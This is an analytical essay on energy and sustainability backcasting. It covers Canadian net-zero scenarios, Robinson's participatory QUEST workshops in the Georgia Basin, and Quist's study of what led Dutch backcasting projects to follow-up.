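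Evidence against the study's assumptions could refute that claim. If houses built to the proposed standards used far more energy than the analysts calculated, the demand figures would be wrong. Biomass deserves particular scrutiny because so much of the scenario's 2025 supply depended on it. Biofuels and waste supplied only 5 per cent of Canada's energy in 2023, but that may reflect a lack of demand rather than a limited supply. A survey showing that forests and farms could not sustain the planned harvest would refute that part of the scenario.

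The cost claim is easier to disprove than the technical one. The analysts had to assume what new oil, gas and electricity would cost decades ahead, and if the true cost was much lower, some of their measures were a poor investment even though they would have worked. The strongest evidence against the studies would be a province or similar country that carried out the whole programme and still didn't save the energy.

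### The regulator's net-zero scenario

Canadian officials now do something close to a backcast. The Canada Energy Regulator (2026) published four scenarios to 2050, three of which have no set end-point. The fourth, Canada Net-zero, starts from the requirement that the country's greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero in 2050. The modellers assume a set of policies, run the model, tighten the policies if emissions are still too high, and run it again. The policies they ended up assuming include a requirement that every new building after 2035 have a low-emission or emission-free main heating source.

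The modellers thus fix the goal but plan forward to reach it, without first describing the economy of 2050. In their scenario, final users need 5 per cent less energy in 2050 than in 2023, compared with 11 per cent more under current policies. This fall averages about 0.2 per cent a year, compared with the 0.3 to 0.9 per cent required in the 1983 study. Demand for fossil fuels falls by only 40 per cent, because carbon capture and offsets deal with the remaining emissions. The scenario also includes new nuclear plants, which Brooks and Casey excluded from a soft path.

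Energy demand in the Canada Energy Regulator's Canada Net-zero scenario ends up close to demand in its Lower scenario, in which the economy grows slowly and oil and gas prices are low. The regulator says efficiency and electric technologies hold demand down in the net-zero case. Both scenarios could meet a target for total energy use of the kind the York team set, but only Canada Net-zero reaches net zero.

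Carbon capture is probably the weakest support for the regulator's end-point. The Pembina Institute (2026), a Canadian clean-energy think tank, notes that oil and gas production does not decline sharply in the net-zero scenario. This depends on large-scale carbon capture in the oil sands, which the institute considers highly uncertain and dependent on policy. When the Canada Energy Regulator tested the assumption by roughly doubling the cost of capture there, oil sands production in 2050 was 27 per cent lower.

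All four scenarios include a federal rule that every new car sold from 2035 must be a zero-emission vehicle. In February 2026, after the modellers had finished, the government announced that it would repeal the rule, so the "current policies" scenario is already out of date as a baseline for the net-zero path.

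## Letting the public choose the future

In the Canadian energy studies, the analysts chose the goals. Robinson's 1990 procedure left open who should choose them and how. As Quist points out, it also had no step involving people outside the research team, although Robinson accepted that the analysis had to connect with policymaking.

In "Future subjunctive: backcasting as social learning" (2003), Robinson proposed that people without expert knowledge build and judge the scenarios. The desired future would emerge from their work rather than being fixed beforehand. He called this second-generation backcasting. For example, a group might start by wanting large gardens and plenty of farmland, discover that the gardens use up the farmland, and only then decide how much of each it wants.

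The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme had already been involving companies, researchers and public interest groups in its backcasting studies since the early 1990s. But Quist reports that key people in the ministries and some leading firms had approved the main assumptions before the individual studies began, including a 40-year horizon and a twentyfold improvement in environmental efficiency. Participants could therefore influence what the future looked like but not how much improvement it had to achieve.

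Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2006), in *Sustainability as a Problem of Design*, give two reasons for letting the public choose. Experts have no mandate to decide which future is best and no special knowledge of the question, and politicians can't make large changes unless enough voters support them. These reasons can conflict, because a research team that mainly wants support for a sustainable future has a motive to steer participants toward one. Robinson's team later argued about this.

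### How the workshops ran

Robinson tried out the approach in the Georgia Basin Futures Project, which covered the region around Vancouver and ran from 1999 to 2004. It cost about $6 million, more than half of it from partners in cash or in kind. The main tool was QUEST, a program made to feel like a computer game, with which participants built and compared scenarios for the next 40 years. Environment Canada's *Interactive Science for Sustainability in the Georgia Basin* (2002), a summary of a talk by Robinson, describes sessions of about seven hours. Later workshops usually lasted half a day. The procedure was roughly as follows:

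1. The group discusses its priorities for the region.
2. It picks the likeliest of four scenarios for the development of the world as a whole. This sets conditions such as population growth and trade in the region.
3. It makes 6 to 10 choices about what it would prefer in the region, for example how densely people should live, how they should travel, how the forests should be managed and what the government should tax.
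4. QUEST calculates the consequences for the environment, the economy and people's well-being.
5. The group compares the results with its priorities, changes its choices and runs QUEST again, ideally until it is satisfied.
6. It discusses how to bring that future about.

Participants chose the global scenario by likelihood because the residents of one region can't decide how the world develops. If they could choose the world they preferred, they could avoid difficult regional decisions. For instance, a group might pick a world in which few people move to Vancouver, and never have to choose between gardens and farmland. Residents have more control over regional matters, so participants chose those by preference.

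The backcast therefore includes a small forecast, which may be wrong. The group can check how much an error would matter by keeping its regional choices and switching to another global scenario. Workshop organizers should leave time for this check, because a plan that works in only one of the four scenarios is fragile.

What a region can choose is not always clear. Robinson and colleagues note that local bodies decide on water conservation, but the province sets forestry policy. Participants were disappointed to find that global events affected their region at all. The researchers suspected that many had not known how strong the connection was.

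The 40-year horizon suited participants, who said that a hundred years was further ahead than they cared about. But 40 years was too short to show much of the effect of forest management or cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The upper part of the 20-to-100-year range that Robinson proposed in 1990 may therefore be hard to use in a public workshop, even for problems that need it.

### What changed in participants' thinking

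The team studied 188 participants in 14 four-hour sessions to find out how the workshops affected people's ideas about sustainability. After using QUEST, participants were more likely to see a link between land use and transport. They also talked more about other species and the environment in general, which surprised the researchers because QUEST contained little biophysical data. The sessions drew attention to collective decisions, such as where to build, as well as personal habits. But participants fairly strongly resisted bringing economic considerations into the discussion.

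Less encouragingly, participants tended to think about sustainability in a rather disorganised way, and the researchers couldn't tell whether QUEST had made this better or worse.

Participants found it easier to suggest causes for a given outcome, such as lower vehicle emissions, than to predict the effects of a given change. Robinson and colleagues infer that backcasting may be more intuitive than forecasting. This is plausible, but they do not describe any forecasting workshops to compare with their own.

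All of this evidence is short-term, because the evaluators did not return later to see whether any effect had lasted. They also belonged to the project and relied partly on what people said about their own behaviour.

About 18,000 people, mostly schoolchildren, played a simple video version at Vancouver's science museum between 2001 and 2003. The team took this as strong evidence that interactive tools engage people. The attendance shows that the format could draw an audience, but not whether the children learned anything.

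### What went wrong

The team had planned to collect a large database of scenarios. According to Environment Canada, Robinson hoped to learn more from it than from an opinion poll, because researchers could see which trade-offs people accepted and how their choices changed from one attempt to the next. The team put QUEST on the web in 2001 so that anyone could submit a scenario, but took it down after several months. People couldn't understand it without someone to explain it, and the team couldn't keep up with answering their questions by email.

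That left the workshops, which produced only several dozen scenarios. Each scenario was also the joint choice of 10 to 15 people, so it may have hidden disagreements among them.

Revision was a more serious problem, because participants are supposed to arrive at the desired future by revising their scenarios. Groups rarely got beyond one scenario and one or two revisions in half a day. QUEST took about four minutes to calculate each result, but discussion took up most of the time. Early versions of QUEST also didn't show which choices had caused which results, so participants had to guess what to change. Most people were unwilling to come for a full day, though many said afterwards that the workshop had been too short.

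The team solved the problem of slow calculations, but too late for its own workshops. It simplified the model slightly, ran every possible combination of choices in advance and stored the results. Eight choices with three options each, for example, make 6,561 scenarios, which would take about 18 days to compute at four minutes each. A group could then see any result immediately, though it would still need time to debate it.

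QUEST also dealt much less well with social questions than with the economy and the environment. The partners cared about poverty, equity and crime, but researchers understood the causes of these too poorly to model them. This limits how far the public can be said to choose the goal. If a group cares most about inequality and the program can't show how its choices affect it, the group has to judge the scenario by other things. For this reason, some members of the team thought quantitative modelling was at best a distraction and at worst misleading, and the team never settled the matter.

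### Can a group choose the wrong future?

The team also disagreed about what to do if participants chose a future that was not sustainable. Several researchers worried that neither they nor QUEST gave people enough guidance about which scenarios were sustainable. Others thought researchers had no right to decide this. The team decided to let participants judge for themselves, while recognising that the design of QUEST strongly influenced their judgement. This decision let the workshops go ahead but did not fully resolve the disagreement.

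Letting the public choose followed from how Robinson and colleagues defined sustainability, as something that emerges when people who understand the consequences discuss the futures they want. By that definition, a group that has looked at the consequences of its scenario and is content with them can hardly be wrong about whether it is sustainable. But they also held that a sustainable society must stay within the carrying capacity of its environment, and a group can be wrong about that. If its scenario has people catching fish faster than the fish can breed, the researchers should say so, whatever the group prefers.

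A harder case is a scenario that is physically possible but harms people outside the workshop. A group might choose cheap petrol and wide roads, see the resulting emissions, and accept them because most of the damage will fall on other countries or come after the 40 years end. QUEST would not show most of that damage. The team's rule would allow the group to make this choice even though the people harmed never agreed to it.

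The workshops probably didn't test the rule very hard. Participants strongly favoured environmental protection and looked for scenarios that achieved it without sacrificing jobs or growth. People who volunteer half a day to discuss sustainability may well differ from their neighbours in this respect.

Who takes part therefore matters a great deal. The team ran case studies in three places: Bowen Island, with about 3,000 people; Richmond, a suburb of 170,000; and Greater Vancouver, an association of 22 municipalities with 2 million people. On Bowen Island the researchers approached residents fairly directly. In the other two places they worked through the local government, which could decide whom to involve. The aims of these partners ranged, in the researchers' words, "from co-learning to education to manipulation". In one case, officials wanted neither the public nor other officials to attend.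 Robinson and colleagues concede that different participants might have reached entirely different conclusions.

In *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making*, Pesch and Quist (2010) ask whom a project should select as participants, how what those few people learn can spread to wider society, and what status the future has in the method. They conclude that backcasting does not deal with all of these satisfactorily. A reader judging a participatory backcast should at least check whether it lists who took part and who invited them.

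### From a scenario to a policy

In all three case studies, the researchers had trouble turning the scenarios into actions a local government could take. QUEST modelled the whole region, but most participants wanted to know what would happen in their own community. Municipal planners sometimes hoped to use it for planning decisions, such as where to add roads, but its maps were too coarse.

Most participants said in interviews afterwards that they saw more connections between issues. But the team had no power to carry out anything the participants proposed. Robinson and colleagues admit that the net effect could be frustrating and disempowering for people who had expected the workshop to lead to action.

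Separate workshops for federal, provincial and municipal officials had similar difficulties. The officials favoured measures such as shifting taxes onto unsustainable practices, but many had trouble distinguishing desirable policies from feasible ones. Some wanted to use QUEST for forecasting, which seemed more realistic to them. Many were also uncomfortable devising policies for scenarios that the researchers had prepared, and would have preferred to build their own. This could be a problem for second-generation backcasting, because officials who don't feel committed to a future that researchers chose may not feel committed to one that the public chose without them either.

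For these workshops, Wilson and colleagues developed their proposal to treat the last step as a decision problem. They were responding to Robinson's 1982 warning that backcasters risk being so vague that anything looks feasible given enough time, or so rigid that their recommendations resemble five-year plans.

When officials apply the method to a QUEST scenario, they take the ends from the future the group chose and the means from the milestones on the way there. For example, if the scenario has solar panels on every roof, tax incentives for panels on new homes are a means. Officials also score each policy against objectives from other parts of the scenario. A rule that limits urban sprawl might score badly on people's freedom to choose where they live, which a planning department working alone could easily miss.

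Wilson and colleagues also place each decision within a wider one, so officials would check a policy on solar panels against the broader aim of reducing greenhouse gases. The method can't supply local detail that wasn't in the scenario.

### What makes follow-up likelier

The best evidence on what happens after the workshops comes from the Netherlands. Quist used documents and about 30 interviews to examine three backcasting projects from the 1990s, five to ten years after they ended. One dealt with alternatives to meat, another with combining farming and other uses of the same land, and the third with food in households. The first two had led to considerable further research, policy and business activity, but the household project had led to very little.

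Comparing the three, Quist found that follow-up was likelier when:

- senior people in the participating organisations protected the project;
- somebody championed its vision of the future;
- participants were closely involved and contributed money or staff time as well as attending;
- they came to hold shared or at least compatible views of the problem and its solution;
- the organisers worked toward follow-up and did not concentrate on academic results;
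- the project developed one vision instead of several.

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. Both successful projects belonged to the same government programme, so they may have shared other advantages. Quist had himself worked on one of the successful projects and on the failed one. After ten years, even the successful projects had produced only niche activities, not the change in the whole food or farming system that the participants had envisaged.

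Some of Quist's findings are uncomfortable for anyone who wants the public to choose. Projects led to considerable follow-up even where participants had little or no influence over how the project ran. Most participants had a moderate influence on the content, while a few key organisations had a lot. Working with a single vision helped, but Robinson had wanted policymakers to compare several. Quist suggests that a project may need a broad group of participants if it aims for public acceptance, and people who see an opportunity for themselves if it aims for action.

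By these standards, the Georgia Basin project was poorly suited to changing policy. Most participants spent only half a day on it, it produced dozens of scenarios, and the researchers felt torn between mobilising the public and doing academically credible work.

Later projects in the Vancouver area gave mixed results. In *Recent Publications*, a list on his website, Robinson summarises "Envisioning sustainability" (2011), a review he wrote with four colleagues. The review found that participation may make people more willing to accept policy proposals, but that the complexity of the choices can overwhelm them. It also concluded that organisers have to design the process as deliberately as the software. The Georgia Basin team had learned this from experience, having planned its model in much more detail than its workshops.

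A company that had been a partner in the project later developed MetroQuest, a version for single cities and metropolitan areas that uses the stored scenarios. Robinson and three colleagues reported in 2014 on its use in Chicago, where the regional planning agency combined online and face-to-face discussion and engaged more than 20,000 residents. The approved plan reflected the priorities residents had expressed. The exercise was much more closely linked to policy than the Georgia Basin workshops, probably in part because the agency that ran it was also writing the plan. However, the plan might have been the same without the residents.

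Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting published up to 2022 and described a growing number of projects that involve citizens, from Sweden to Japan. But they found only a few attempts to compare backcasting projects systematically. A city considering such workshops therefore has little evidence for estimating how often they lead to policy changes.
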